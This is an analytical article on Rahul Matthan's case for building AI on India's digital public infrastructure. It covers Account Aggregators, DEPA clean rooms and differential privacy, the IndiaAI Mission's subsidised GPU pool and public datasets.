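# Rahul Matthan on Digital Public Infrastructure as a Foundation for AI in India

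## India's digital public infrastructure and Matthan's case for joining AI to it

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared, interoperable digital systems, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange, on which public bodies and companies build services. India runs some of the largest. Its Aadhaar system gives residents a biometric identity number, its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts, and newer systems move personal data between organisations with the person's consent. Rahul Matthan, an Indian technology lawyer, argues that this infrastructure gives India its own way of governing data, and that joining artificial intelligence (AI) to it could help people whom digital services have so far served badly.

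Matthan is a founding partner of the law firm Trilegal, where he heads the technology practice, and writes a weekly column, Ex Machina, for the business newspaper Mint. His profile page, Carnegie Endowment's *Rahul Matthan*, lists two books, *Privacy 3.0* and *The Third Way: India's Revolutionary Approach to Data Governance* (2023). He helped the government develop its data privacy law and, according to a podcast interview, Law and Other Things' *The Third Way*, sat on an official committee on non-personal data. During India's G20 presidency in 2023, he advised the Ministry of Finance on DPI. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) also names him among the drafters of the India AI Governance Guidelines, along with Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the volunteer technology body iSPIRT. Matthan is therefore assessing policies that he helped to shape.

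### Aadhaar, UPI and data exchange

Governments usually digitise a service by identifying a need, such as an identity register, and hiring a vendor to build it. Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the DPI Approach?*, argue that this tends to produce closed systems that work poorly together and leave the state dependent on the vendor for every upgrade. Under the DPI approach, the state sets a few common protocols, the technical rules by which separate systems exchange messages. Banks, start-ups and public agencies can then build any service that follows the protocols. Sankritik and Shetty compare the arrangement to an hourglass, with a few core standards at the narrow waist and many different applications above.

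Aadhaar is the identity layer. In Mercatus Center's *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*, an interview that the economist Shruti Rajagopalan recorded for the podcast Ideas of India on January 22, 2024, Matthan estimated that before Aadhaar only 200 to 250 million people, in a country of 1.4 billion, had a driving licence, passport or tax card. Voter cards reached more people, but he called their history patchy. India had issued more than 1.44 billion Aadhaar numbers by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says*. That figure counts enrolments, not how often people use Aadhaar. Matthan told Rajagopalan that he had authenticated himself against the central Aadhaar database only twice, and that he usually refuses when a business asks for his card.

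UPI is the payments layer. A customer of one bank can pay through another bank's app, or through Google Pay or PhonePe, and a shopkeeper needs only one QR code for all of them. Matthan said UPI was handling about 12 billion transactions a month in early 2024. It completed its tenth year in August 2026 and carries the largest volume of real-time retail payments in the world, as Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) note in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*. Although UPI's protocols are open, Google Pay and PhonePe together handle close to 80 per cent of payments, Matthan said in the same interview. He considers this healthy competition, since a user whose payment fails on one app can switch to the other at once.

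The data exchange layer is the youngest. India's framework for it is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which the financial sector adopted first. Licensed intermediaries called Account Aggregators carry financial data between institutions on a customer's instruction and cannot read it. In *Inflection Point*, an April 2023 column, Matthan called this the world's largest open banking rollout, with 1.1 billion accounts and more than 5 million completed transfer requests. That is less than one request for every 200 accounts, so the number of accounts indicates the system's potential reach rather than how much people were using it at that point.

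The layers also differ in who controls them. A single government authority holds the Aadhaar database. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company with banks and payment firms on its board, runs the switch that UPI payments pass through. Account Aggregators have no central switch, and Matthan counted about seven operating in early 2024. He sees a pattern in which the higher layers can be more decentralised without losing efficiency. Because the systems grouped under DPI are built so differently, success in payments is weak evidence about data exchange. Rajkotwala and Jadhav point out that no Indian statute defines DPI or states which safeguards such a system must have.

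### The "third way"

Matthan's larger claim concerns regulation, and it builds on a well-known classification by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Her book *Digital Empires* (2023) distinguishes a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese model and a rights-driven European model. In *The Third Way*, a column that shares its title with his book, Matthan regroups the models by who decides what people can do online. In the United States, technology companies decide through the design of their platforms and their terms of service. He argues that companies such as Alibaba also built the platforms on which people in China depend, though they operate under strict state supervision, so he groups the two countries together. He treats Europe separately because its governments write detailed rules and compel companies to follow them.

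Rajagopalan objected that China deserves its own category, which would make India's model the fourth way. Matthan defended the grouping as the one that suits his question, then conceded, "Maybe I'm overfitting just because I like three." The number of models doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on the contrast between rules built into a system's design and rules written into law.

He criticizes both. Companies that govern by design serve narrow interests, which are shareholder interests in the United States and national security in China. European regulation aims to serve the public interest but arrives after the harm has happened. His example is the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers had largely drafted before generative AI appeared and then had to rework in the last year of negotiation.

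Matthan combines them through a techno-legal approach, which writes legal rules into the design of a technical system so that taking part means complying. Parliament enacts principles general enough to outlast a change in technology, a regulator translates them into the protocols of the shared infrastructure, and companies innovate freely on top of that infrastructure. When the technology changes, the regulator amends the protocol rather than the statute. Matthan's favourite illustration is the UPI sound box, a small speaker on a market stall that announces each incoming payment in the shopkeeper's language. Its makers did not need anyone's permission, because the device only reads aloud a confirmation that the protocol already produces.

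Matthan argues that a rule in code binds better than a rule in a statute. A company that breaks an ordinary law benefits at once, and the regulator must then discover the breach, prove it and impose a penalty that the company may have budgeted for. Under a protocol, a message that does not conform fails, so the forbidden transaction never happens, which is why Matthan calls protocols "binary". A company also cannot easily leave a protocol, because it would lose contact with everyone who uses it. Matthan credits the idea to the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, who argued around the turn of the century that on the internet code regulates behaviour as law does. Matthan adds that the state should write the protocols and leave the applications to others.

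Matthan's argument depends on two conditions. The first, which he states himself, is that the network must be valuable enough that companies cannot do without it. UPI meets this condition, but a new protocol with few users does not, and companies can avoid its rules by not joining. The second is that software must be able to check whether the rules are followed. It can confirm that a customer approved a data transfer, but not that the customer understood the request, and it cannot track the data once the recipient has a readable copy. Matthan touches on this difficulty in the same interview when he describes the "privacy paradox", in which informed consent now requires more information than any person can absorb. He doubts that finer control would help someone who cannot follow the technology. A well-designed protocol makes consent easy to record and enforce, but it does not help people understand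 what they are agreeing to.

India's history also differs from Matthan's model. The model begins with legal principles, but India built its systems first and had no data protection law for more than a decade, so people relied mostly on the protections in the protocols. Rajagopalan argued that UPI allows innovation without permission only to those already inside, because the central bank decides who may offer payment services. Matthan agreed, but replied that a digital system cannot overrule banking policy and that DPI works within "the art of the possible". He also worries that regulators lack the skill to keep protocols up to date, and would give that job to independent standards bodies like those that maintain the web. The "third way" is thus partly a description of what India has done and partly a proposal for what it should do. The description is open to dispute, since Trikanad, Katira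 and colleagues (2026), in *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India*, find that six Indian systems fall short even of the government's own claims.

In ORF America's *Anit Mukherjee's Interview in Mondato*, Mukherjee similarly places India between American freedom to experiment and tight European rules, and calls its course "guided innovation".

### What AI is supposed to add

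In *Looking Back on 2023*, Matthan (2023) named DPI and AI as the two stories of the year. He had already connected them in *Inflection Point*, prompted by a speech that Nandan Nilekani, the architect of Aadhaar, gave in Bangalore at an event of People+ai, an initiative of a foundation Nilekani backs. Matthan reports Nilekani as saying that DPI had not been able to solve some problems, but that two developments had now matured together. Generative AI allowed people to ask for information in ordinary conversation, and Bhashini, an AI translation system that India had built, could translate that conversation between the country's languages. A person who reads poorly, or has never learned to use an app, could ask a question aloud and get an answer.

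Matthan's main example is Jugalbandi, a project that uses OpenAI's GPT models to build WhatsApp and Telegram chatbots. Citizens can ask these chatbots whether they qualify for a government scheme or benefit. He writes that adding Bhashini will let them ask aloud in the language they speak best. DPI had delivered the same school content to everyone, and he expects AI to adapt lessons to each pupil. He mentions a pilot in Kuthulam, Tamil Nadu, that was having "considerable success". He also warns of bias in AI decisions and privacy risks in conversational systems, and asks for regulation that fits Indian circumstances.

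The column offers little evidence. It gives no results for Jugalbandi and no measure of the school pilot's success. Matthan is confident partly because two of Nilekani's earlier speeches had proved right, one in 2005 on the move to cloud computing and one in 2017 that introduced DEPA. But the 2017 speech proposed a system that India later built, which is different from forecasting what a technology will do. The chatbot, as Matthan describes it, also doesn't depend much on DPI. It needs a language model, a messaging app, a translation system and the rules of the schemes. Aadhaar or UPI would matter later, when the citizen applies and the state pays.

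Matthan described the relation between DPI and AI more exactly a year later in *Diversity Through AI*, dated June 5, 2024 in the *Ex Machina* archive. He explains that DPI reaches a whole population by breaking a process into parts and standardising them, so that the service is the same whoever provides it. This reduces variety, so the service suits typical users better than others. India tried to address this by letting private companies adapt the standard parts to their own customers, but Matthan judges that this has only half worked, because companies still struggle to serve people with little money and little digital skill. He thinks AI could close the gap by adjusting to each user's language and habits, so that people no longer have to learn the system's way of doing things.

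The column's worked example came from an event in Bangalore the month before, evidently the People+ai gathering of May 7, 2024 covered in Northeast Herald's *India aims to be the AI use-case capital of the world*. Setu, a financial services company, showed a personal finance assistant that ran entirely inside WhatsApp. The assistant first fetches the user's financial records through the Account Aggregator system. It uses them to identify income, existing loans and spending patterns, and to estimate how much the user can spare. If the user then wants a refrigerator, the assistant searches several e-commerce sites for the best price, checks the financing available to them, and returns four or five options that fit their circumstances.

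The Account Aggregator system supplies records from different institutions through one channel, the shopping sites' own interfaces supply the prices, and AI supplies the conversation. Matthan acknowledges that only the conversation is new, since other finance apps could reach similar results once they joined the Account Aggregator system. He was impressed that a daunting subject had become easy to discuss in a familiar chat window.

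That claim is modest and plausible. The demonstration did not test whether the advice was good, or whether an assistant that offers both the purchase and the loan would ever tell a user to buy nothing. Its imagined customer has bank records, a smartphone and access to credit, so he is not the kind of person Matthan says DPI has failed. Matthan gave Rajagopalan an example that fits such people better, a payment system for basic phones. In a demonstration of that system, a caller asked to pay his wife 200 rupees, and the software authenticated him, worked out which contact was his wife and asked him to confirm.

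### Two claims to keep apart

These examples support the claim that AI improves services built on DPI. Matthan also argues that DPI supplies what AI needs, above all data that companies and public bodies can use under enforceable rules. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure*, likewise say that each benefits the other. The World Economic Forum (2026) sees the greatest opportunity in combining the two. Kapur and Narayanan (2026), in *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, are more reserved and advise governments to draw lessons from DPI without treating it as a blueprint for public investment in AI.

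Either claim could be true without the other. A chatbot can make DPI far easier to use even if DPI does little to help anyone build the chatbot. Setu's assistant reads one person's records, at their request, to answer their question, and India designed Account Aggregators for this kind of exchange. Training a model may require the records of millions of people, for uses that nobody could specify when those people gave consent.

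Matthan has been consistently enthusiastic about AI. In the 2024 interview he called it the first general-purpose technology since electricity. In January 2025, according to the *Ex Machina* archive, he praised an official report on AI regulation for its light touch but objected to its reliance on principles from the Global North. In keeping with his "third way", he asked for a framework closer to India's interests. He was more cautious in April 2025. In *Letter from 2035*, Matthan (2025) imagined people coming to depend on AI agents without noticing, and argued that society should settle the agents' legal and social role before that happens.

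Matthan's position on data had shifted by May 2025. That month he wrote in *Ex Machina* that connecting institutions' systems for data portability had proved harder than its builders expected, and that digital credentials held by individuals would be far simpler. A week later he argued that the principle of collecting as little data as possible, a foundation of privacy law since the 1970s, was fast losing its relevance in the age of AI. He does not abandon the techno-legal approach in either column, but he moves somewhat away from the particular rules and pipelines that India had been building into its systems. The columns matter much more to the claim that DPI supplies what AI needs than to the claim that AI improves DPI.

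The government has adopted much of the vocabulary. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) summarises the AI guidelines of November 2025 as combining voluntary measures with "techno-legal instruments". The guidelines also recommend integrating AI with DPI, and a white paper from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser took up the same theme that December, according to SFLC.in's *DPI*. The guidelines show the idea's influence within government, but they are not independent evidence that it works, because Matthan and Sharma both sat on the drafting committee.

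## Sharing personal data for AI: consent managers and clean rooms

The claim that DPI can supply AI with data rests mostly on DEPA, whose most developed use is in lending. In his February 2025 column *Consent Managers*, Matthan describes how a lender gets access to a loan applicant's bank records. The lender sends a request to an intermediary, called an Account Aggregator in finance, which forwards it to the borrower. If she agrees, the intermediary passes her consent to the bank and instructs it to give the lender access to the records, which the intermediary itself cannot read. The request is a "consent artefact", a standard digital document stating which data the lender wants, why, and for how long.

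Matthan says in *Tech Solutions for Use Limitation* that the system had processed nearly 125 million consents by November 2024. That was far more than the roughly 5 million completed transfers of April 2023, although not every consent ends in a transfer.

Matthan often cites Account Aggregators as an example of privacy law written into code. But in the same column he admits that the system has an important gap. It does not enforce use limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. Once a lender has the records, nothing in the system stops it from searching them for sales leads. The consent artefact records only the lender's promise, so the system still has the weakness Matthan finds in ordinary statutes.

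Matthan describes a fix proposed in a research paper. The system would encrypt the borrower's records, split them into pieces and spread the pieces across several computing nodes, so that no single node held anything useful. Instead of receiving the data, the lender would submit a small program. A "consent prover" would check the program against the purposes the borrower had approved, and the nodes would then run it jointly and return only the result. Matthan writes that this would complete the set of privacy principles implemented in code. It would narrow the gap, but the lender could still use the result for something else, and a person or body would have to decide whether a given program counts as "loan assessment". Matthan accepts that India would need a new kind of institution to make that decision, and that the nodes would have to belong to organisations with different incentives.

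### Consent managers and the data protection law

The DPDP Act of 2023 created the role of consent manager but said little about it. Most companies assumed the term had its European meaning, a specialist firm that records website visitors' agreement to privacy terms and cookies, and many designed products to match. Under draft Rule 4, published in January 2025, a consent manager would instead run a platform on which people give, review and withdraw consent, and through which their data can move between organisations without the consent manager being able to read it. Matthan concluded that the government had copied the Account Aggregator and would probably register only similar bodies. On his reading, DEPA had gained a legal basis in every sector that adopts it, not only in finance.

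Matthan welcomed the result but disliked the name. People often call DEPA a consent management framework, but he has long objected that consent is only the means by which a person authorises a transfer. DEPA provides data portability, the ability to move one's records between organisations. He thinks officials wrote the loose label into the Act without realising that privacy lawyers elsewhere used it differently.

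The government notified the final rules on November 13, 2025, with start dates in three phases, as DLA Piper's *Data Protection in India* explains. The rules still bar consent managers from reading the data they transmit, as Matthan described. His account of how widely the design would apply is less certain, because the Act gives people no right to data portability. A hospital, for example, has no general duty to send a patient's records wherever she asks. Companies can register as consent managers from November 13, 2026, according to the legal publisher Mondaq, but the Act's main duties on notice and consent do not start until May 13, 2027, six months later.

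### Matthan's case against the old privacy principles

Three months after welcoming the draft rules, Matthan argued that the principles behind them had outlived their purpose. Ex Machina's *Big Data Protection* traces them to a 1973 American government report, which set out the Fair Information Practice Principles that most privacy laws still follow, India's included. His argument has five premises:

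1. The principles suited a time when computing and storage were scarce. Few organisations could process enough data to threaten privacy, and limits cost little because extra data brought little benefit.
2. Organisations now use data in everything they do, so no notice can list all the data they process or every use they will make of them.
3. AI finds uses that nobody could have imagined when an organisation collected the data, so the original consent cannot cover them.
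4. AI works better with more data and longer records. Minimisation shrinks the training set, and deletion destroys the medical history against which a system could judge a new reading.
5. Newer methods can protect privacy without restricting the data. Matthan names anonymisation, data trusts, confidential computing and federated learning, which trains a model where the data sit and pools only what it has learned.

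He concludes that a law which simply limits data gives up the benefits of AI to avoid risks that technology could manage.

The third premise is persuasive for training a model, because asking for fresh consent is impractical when a developer wants the old records of a million patients. It is less persuasive for Matthan's own examples, which are fitness-tracker records that might reveal a risk of disease, and people without a credit history whose other data might show that they would repay a loan. In each case, a company can ask one identifiable person who stands to benefit, and Account Aggregators exist to make asking easy.

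The conclusion depends on the fifth premise, because the first four show only that privacy rules now have greater drawbacks than they did. Some techniques on Matthan's list support that premise better than others. Confidential computing is a stronger candidate than simple anonymisation, which a government handbook on AI training rejects because outsiders can often re-identify people and because removing details makes the data less useful, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026).

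The argument partly conflicts with his praise for Account Aggregators. In November 2024 he admired the consent artefact because it built in notice, purpose specification, retention limits and minimisation, but by May 2025 he considered those principles unfit for purpose. He had already raised some doubts in an October 2024 column, listed in the Ex Machina archive, where he wrote that consent borrows from contract law and that tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm, might deal better with modern privacy injuries.

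His point about portability partly resolves the problem. A borrower who sends her own bank records to a lender makes a choice she can understand, and she soon sees the result. *Big Data Protection* gives no reason to take that choice away. Its argument does count against using consent to gather training data, and in that respect it conflicts with the law. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva explains that, under the DPDP Act, a developer who trains on personal data needs either consent or one of the Act's listed "legitimate uses". The Act exempts data that people have made public themselves, but policy experts quoted in Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal* (2025) consider the exemption extremely hard to apply to large collections scraped from the web.

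### How DEPA for AI training would work

DEPA's designers had already proposed a different way to share training data. In *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues accept that privacy laws call for specific, real-time consent, but argue that data sharing also needs technical safeguards. Their framework, DEPA for AI training, handles de-identified records in bulk.

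In *DEPA Private Inferencing* and related posts, iSPIRT volunteers describe an example that shows how the parts work together. Three drug companies are developing treatments for the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model of who responds to treatment, and none wants to show its data to a rival. They first sign machine-readable electronic contracts that state who may use which data, for what purpose and on what terms. Each company then uploads its encrypted data to a confidential clean room.

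The clean room relies on a feature of modern processors called a trusted execution environment, which isolates a computation from the rest of the machine so even the cloud provider cannot inspect it. Before any data are decrypted there, the hardware must produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof that it is running the approved code. The software then joins the three datasets and trains the model. Only the model and the logs leave the clean room, and auditors can use the logs to check what happened.

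Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, describes this as the model travelling to the data, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). In the drug example, though, the data travel too, and each company keeps the power to decide who can read its data. This matters for security because the companies must trust the processor's maker, the approved code and whoever approves it.

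A patient's details could also leave the clean room inside the model itself, because models sometimes memorise records from their training data and reproduce them later. Differential privacy addresses this risk.

### Spending a privacy budget

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that includes some random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. M satisfies differential privacy at level ε (epsilon) if, for every such D, D′ and S:

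Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

With ε at 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. A result with a 20 per cent chance of appearing without a patient's record can then have at most a 22.1 per cent chance with it, so anyone who sees the result learns very little about whether the patient was in the data. With ε at 5, the factor is about 148, and a result with a 0.5 per cent chance could rise to 74 per cent. A system can therefore satisfy the definition and still protect people poorly. Practical systems often add a second parameter, δ (delta), which is a small allowance added to the right-hand side.

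Each use of the data adds to the possible loss of privacy. Suppose a hospital sets a total budget of ε = 1. One training run uses 0.5 and a second uses 0.3, which leaves 0.2. If a third developer requests a run that would use 0.3, the system must refuse it, or the developer must add more noise and accept a less accurate model. Adding up the values is the simplest accounting method, though tighter ones exist. The budget also has to cover a patient's records at every hospital that holds them. If three hospitals hold her records and each allows a total of 1, her combined exposure could reach 3, where the factor is about 20.

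The noise distorts results for small groups the most. For a simple count, the standard method adds an average error of 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 people with diabetes, but it makes a count of 12 people with a rare disorder useless.

### What is running and what is planned

The one production deployment that iSPIRT describes checks for existing bank accounts rather than training a model. A financial technology company sends its customers' encrypted details to a clean room that contains a particular bank's customer list, and gets back a yes or no on whether each customer already has an account there. iSPIRT reports more than 2 million of these checks in the first two weeks, nearly all answered in under a tenth of a second. If the clean room works as described, it closes much of the gap that Matthan identified, because the bank can neither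 keep the customers' details nor use them for anything else. The company still learns whether each customer has an account at the bank, and the clean room cannot control how the company uses that information.

iSPIRT offers open-source software for training AI models, with demonstrations on COVID-19 data, brain tumour scans and credit defaults. The demonstrations show that the software's components work together, but not that hospitals or banks will contribute real records on standard terms.

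The government backed the training framework on October 30, 2026, when S. Krishnan, the senior official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, unveiled the DEPA for AI Training Handbook in Bengaluru. The ministry prepared the Handbook with iSPIRT, and they present the framework as India's DPI for AI. They say it could unlock $500 billion in AI-driven value by 2030 and link it to a credit shortage of 20 to 25 trillion rupees among small businesses. The framework is still a draft. Abrar (2026), in *India's DEPA Framework*, reports that pilots in finance and healthcare are still being planned, so no experience yet supports the $500 billion figure.

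### The dispute over the Handbook

The Handbook soon drew criticism, and iSPIRT replied in a post that appears beside *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*. iSPIRT does not name the critics, who might put their objections more strongly. By its account, they argue that the framework gives individuals too little say, that it repeats what Finland's Findata and Britain's National Health Service already do, and that its benefits go to institutions and model builders.

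iSPIRT cites a Canadian stroke registry that asked every patient to opt in. Of the patients who consented, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of those who did not consent. A model trained only on the first group would have learned little about the patients most likely to die. This is good evidence against making opt-in consent the only basis for including patients in a medical dataset. It does not show that patients should have no say, since a registry can let them opt out or ask an ethics committee to approve each use.

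iSPIRT adds that consent to training is hard to revoke, because nobody can reliably remove one person's influence from a finished model without retraining it. That is true of models trained in clean rooms as well. Differential privacy makes the influence small, but the fact that training is hard to undo is also a reason to ask people beforehand.

The legal position is less settled than the technical one. In iSPIRT's drug example, the patients agreed to share data only with the company that ran their trial, and many of them can no longer be reached. iSPIRT's volunteers say that a clean room removes the need for consent to data sharing, because no other party receives the raw records. But the DPDP Act covers the processing of personal data, and training a model in a clean room is still processing. Developers might argue that de-identified records are no longer personal data, though the Handbook's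 warning about re-identification weakens that argument. iSPIRT also says that developers should get consent wherever the law requires it, which leaves open how often the framework could do without it.

iSPIRT replies to doubts about DEPA's novelty that it adds a common set of rules for combining existing tools, just as Aadhaar used existing biometrics and UPI used existing QR codes. iSPIRT points to a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating agreements and connecting their systems. Standard electronic contracts could plausibly shorten that work. They would help less if the delay came from disagreements about risk and reward, which each hospital's lawyers would still have to settle before anyone could write the terms into code.

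iSPIRT's weakest answer is to the objection about who benefits. It points to the Handbook's "data collaboratives", bodies through which individuals could bargain collectively with AI companies and share in the proceeds. But in an earlier post, iSPIRT's volunteers expected most collaboratives to be for-profit businesses that sign agreements with data providers and pass the payments on to them. The providers in the drug example are the companies that ran the trials, and the post mentions no payment to the patients.

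## Shared computing power and datasets: does the model carry over to AI?

AI developers need computing power as well as data. Since 2024 the Indian government has subsidised both through the IndiaAI Mission, and it increasingly describes AI infrastructure in DPI terms. Matthan has written very little about the Mission, so the case for extending the model to chips and public datasets comes mainly from the government.

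### The IndiaAI Mission in late 2026

The Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about Rs 10,372 crore (roughly $1.3 billion; a crore is 10 million). Carnegie Endowment (2024) puts the share for computing power at about Rs 4,568 crore, or 44 per cent. The website veda.ng, citing an annex to a parliamentary answer, lists Rs 1,943 crore for financing start-ups, Rs 883 crore for skills and Rs 200 crore (under 2 per cent of the budget) for AIKosh, the Mission's public platform for datasets and models. By February 9, 2026, the body that runs the Mission had received only Rs 401 crore, or 3.9 per cent of the total.

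The Mission has assembled far more computing power than that sum could buy, because it does not own most of the chips. Private cloud companies bid to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, at a fixed hourly price, then buy and install them. The Mission sends approved users to these companies and pays part of the bill. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports 14 suppliers with data centres in six cities, all reached through one portal. The first target was 10,000 GPUs. The total passed 34,000 in May 2025, according to *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a release from the government's press office, PIB. A minister told parliament in March 2026 that it had reached 38,231.

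Officials usually quote a price of about Rs 65 an hour, well under a dollar, but the best chips cost more. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives an average winning bid of nearly Rs 115 an hour, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, which developers use to train large models. The Mission pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's costs, which would reduce the average to Rs 69 and the H100 to Rs 84. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, estimates that foreign cloud companies charge the equivalent of Rs 325 to 363 an hour for the older A100. Amazon Web Services, one of those companies, helped to fund the group's project.

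The Centre says users register on the portal, which checks their identity and eligibility through DigiLocker, the government's digital document store, and then submit a short proposal. Established researchers who want no subsidy can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours automatically if chips are available. A committee judges every subsidy request on its clarity, national importance and social benefit, and on the team's experience.

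Government bodies have been the largest group of users. Of the 190 projects the Mission had approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government entities and 46 to start-ups and small companies, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). By August the Mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to another parliamentary reply reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running at once would supply that many hours in about ten days. But the official total evidently leaves out the largest model builders, since Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, alone reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

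The government has also selected 20 proposals for new AI models, whose developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched its Chariot-1 language and speech models on November 26, 2026, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the state was set to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing. Subsidising a company in return for a stake is closer to industrial policy than to DPI.

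### A common protocol and a subsidised pool

Matthan briefly discusses computing power in *Diversity Through AI*, his June 2024 column. He realised at the Bangalore event that users could get it from many "micro data centres" through an interoperable protocol, instead of from one massive data centre. He mentions this as one of the ideas he encountered there but does not develop it.

The idea was evidently Open Cloud Compute, a People+ai project launched on May 7, 2024, which BloombergQuint's *Nilekani-Backed Open Cloud Compute Could Challenge Big Tech's Data Centre Raj* described as a "UPI moment" for cloud computing. Rajagopalan, Bhojwani and Lall (2024), in *Mid-Q1CY24 update for [OCC]* set out the plan a few months before the launch. (Swaroop Rajagopalan is not the economist who interviewed Matthan.) A customer would search a shared directory of suppliers, compare prices, check each supplier's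 digital certificates and book through one standard set of messages, whoever owned the machines. Small, little-known data centres could then compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The team's stated goal for 2024 was to complete more than one transaction.

The Mission runs a subsidised pool that connects many suppliers to many users through a single point of access, with the government setting prices by auction and deciding who deserves support. Such a protocol would also connect them through a single point of access, but it would organise a market in which suppliers set their own prices and serve anyone who pays.

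The economics of chips make that rationing hard to avoid. A payment protocol can serve another user at almost no cost, and each new user makes it more useful to everyone else. When one developer uses a GPU-hour, nobody else can, and an hour that nobody uses is lost while the chip keeps ageing. Suppose a GPU costs its owner Rs 100 an hour, used or not. If customers rent it for only 22 per cent of its working life, each rented hour must bring in about Rs 455 to cover the cost. A protocol may help the owner find customers, but someone still has to buy the chip and bear the loss when it stands idle.

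The size of a data centre also matters, because training one of the most advanced models can take 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs in a single run, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. Those chips must exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so a booking protocol cannot make scattered small data centres a substitute for a large one. Small centres suit inference, which means running a finished model, because each user's question is a separate job. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), the consultant Abhijeet Kate estimates that more than 60 per cent of start-ups requesting access want chips for inference, although training still takes about 80 per cent of the hours consumed. Matthan's remark could therefore hold for most applicants but only a minority of computing hours.

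The techno-legal approach would also be weaker here. It works only when companies cannot do without the network, and Indian start-ups have an alternative. The founders Rajagopalan and colleagues interviewed often had $300,000 to $400,000 in free credits from global cloud companies, enough to last up to three years. Those companies also supplied ready-made tools, whereas a start-up using an Indian supplier might need three or four engineers to manage the same work. A start-up that disliked the rules in an Indian computing protocol could stay with its global cloud company.

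India also has much less control over the GPUs it shares than over UPI. It can amend UPI's specifications when it wants to, but it imports almost all its GPUs. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* quotes the ministry as saying that they are "primarily manufactured in one country". Export controls or a shortage could limit the pool's growth, however well India designed the portal.

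### Idle chips and unmet demand

Only about a fifth of the Mission's GPUs were in use in early 2026. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Veda.ng gives more detailed figures from an *Economic Times* report on a letter that IndiaAI sent to suppliers. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418. The Mission's portal had listed 22,754 as allocated in November 2025, so official counts of allocated chips are a poor measure of how many are in use.

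The problem remained in October. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. The government was preparing to let suppliers sell computing time abroad at commercial rates until Indian demand recovered. It had also changed the terms for its next 10,000 GPUs. It would buy five years of computing time on them in advance and then distribute it to applicants.

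That change moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. Ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours. At the two hourly prices the official used as examples, Rs 57 and Rs 168, those hours would cost between about Rs 2,500 crore and Rs 7,400 crore, before any payments from users. The Mission's allocation for computing is Rs 4,568 crore. The final bill depends on which chips suppliers offer, but unused capacity would cost the government much more in a chip pool than in a payment protocol.

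The Mission's chief executive expects demand to require more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity*. The best argument for that view is that people want the chips but cannot get them on usable terms. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) describes eligibility rules, uncertain renewals and delayed installations at two suppliers. Some users adapting a model to their own data can lease chips for only seven days at a time. Kate told Singh that this creates "real operational risk". A company that has promised customers a fixed price for a year cannot build a service on such terms.

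This defence is partly convincing. It explains how chips can sit idle while applicants are frustrated, and it supports the case for Open Cloud Compute, since an open market could put to use machines that a committee leaves idle. But it is a reason to fix the access rules before adding chips. Better rules also would not help start-ups that cannot afford their share of the bill, or persuade those with free credits elsewhere to switch. The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn't* found start-ups choosing Microsoft, Amazon and Google because of such credits.

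### Public datasets

Datasets fit the DPI model better than chips do. Once a dataset has been collected and cleaned, a thousand developers can copy it at little extra cost, and no developer's copy leaves less for the others. PIB reports that AIKosh had 7,541 datasets and 273 AI models in February 2026, up from 3,528 datasets the previous November. The datasets include census data, satellite images and material in Indian languages. By December 2025 the platform had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, which is modest for a national platform. The number of datasets also doesn't show how many are good enough to train a model.

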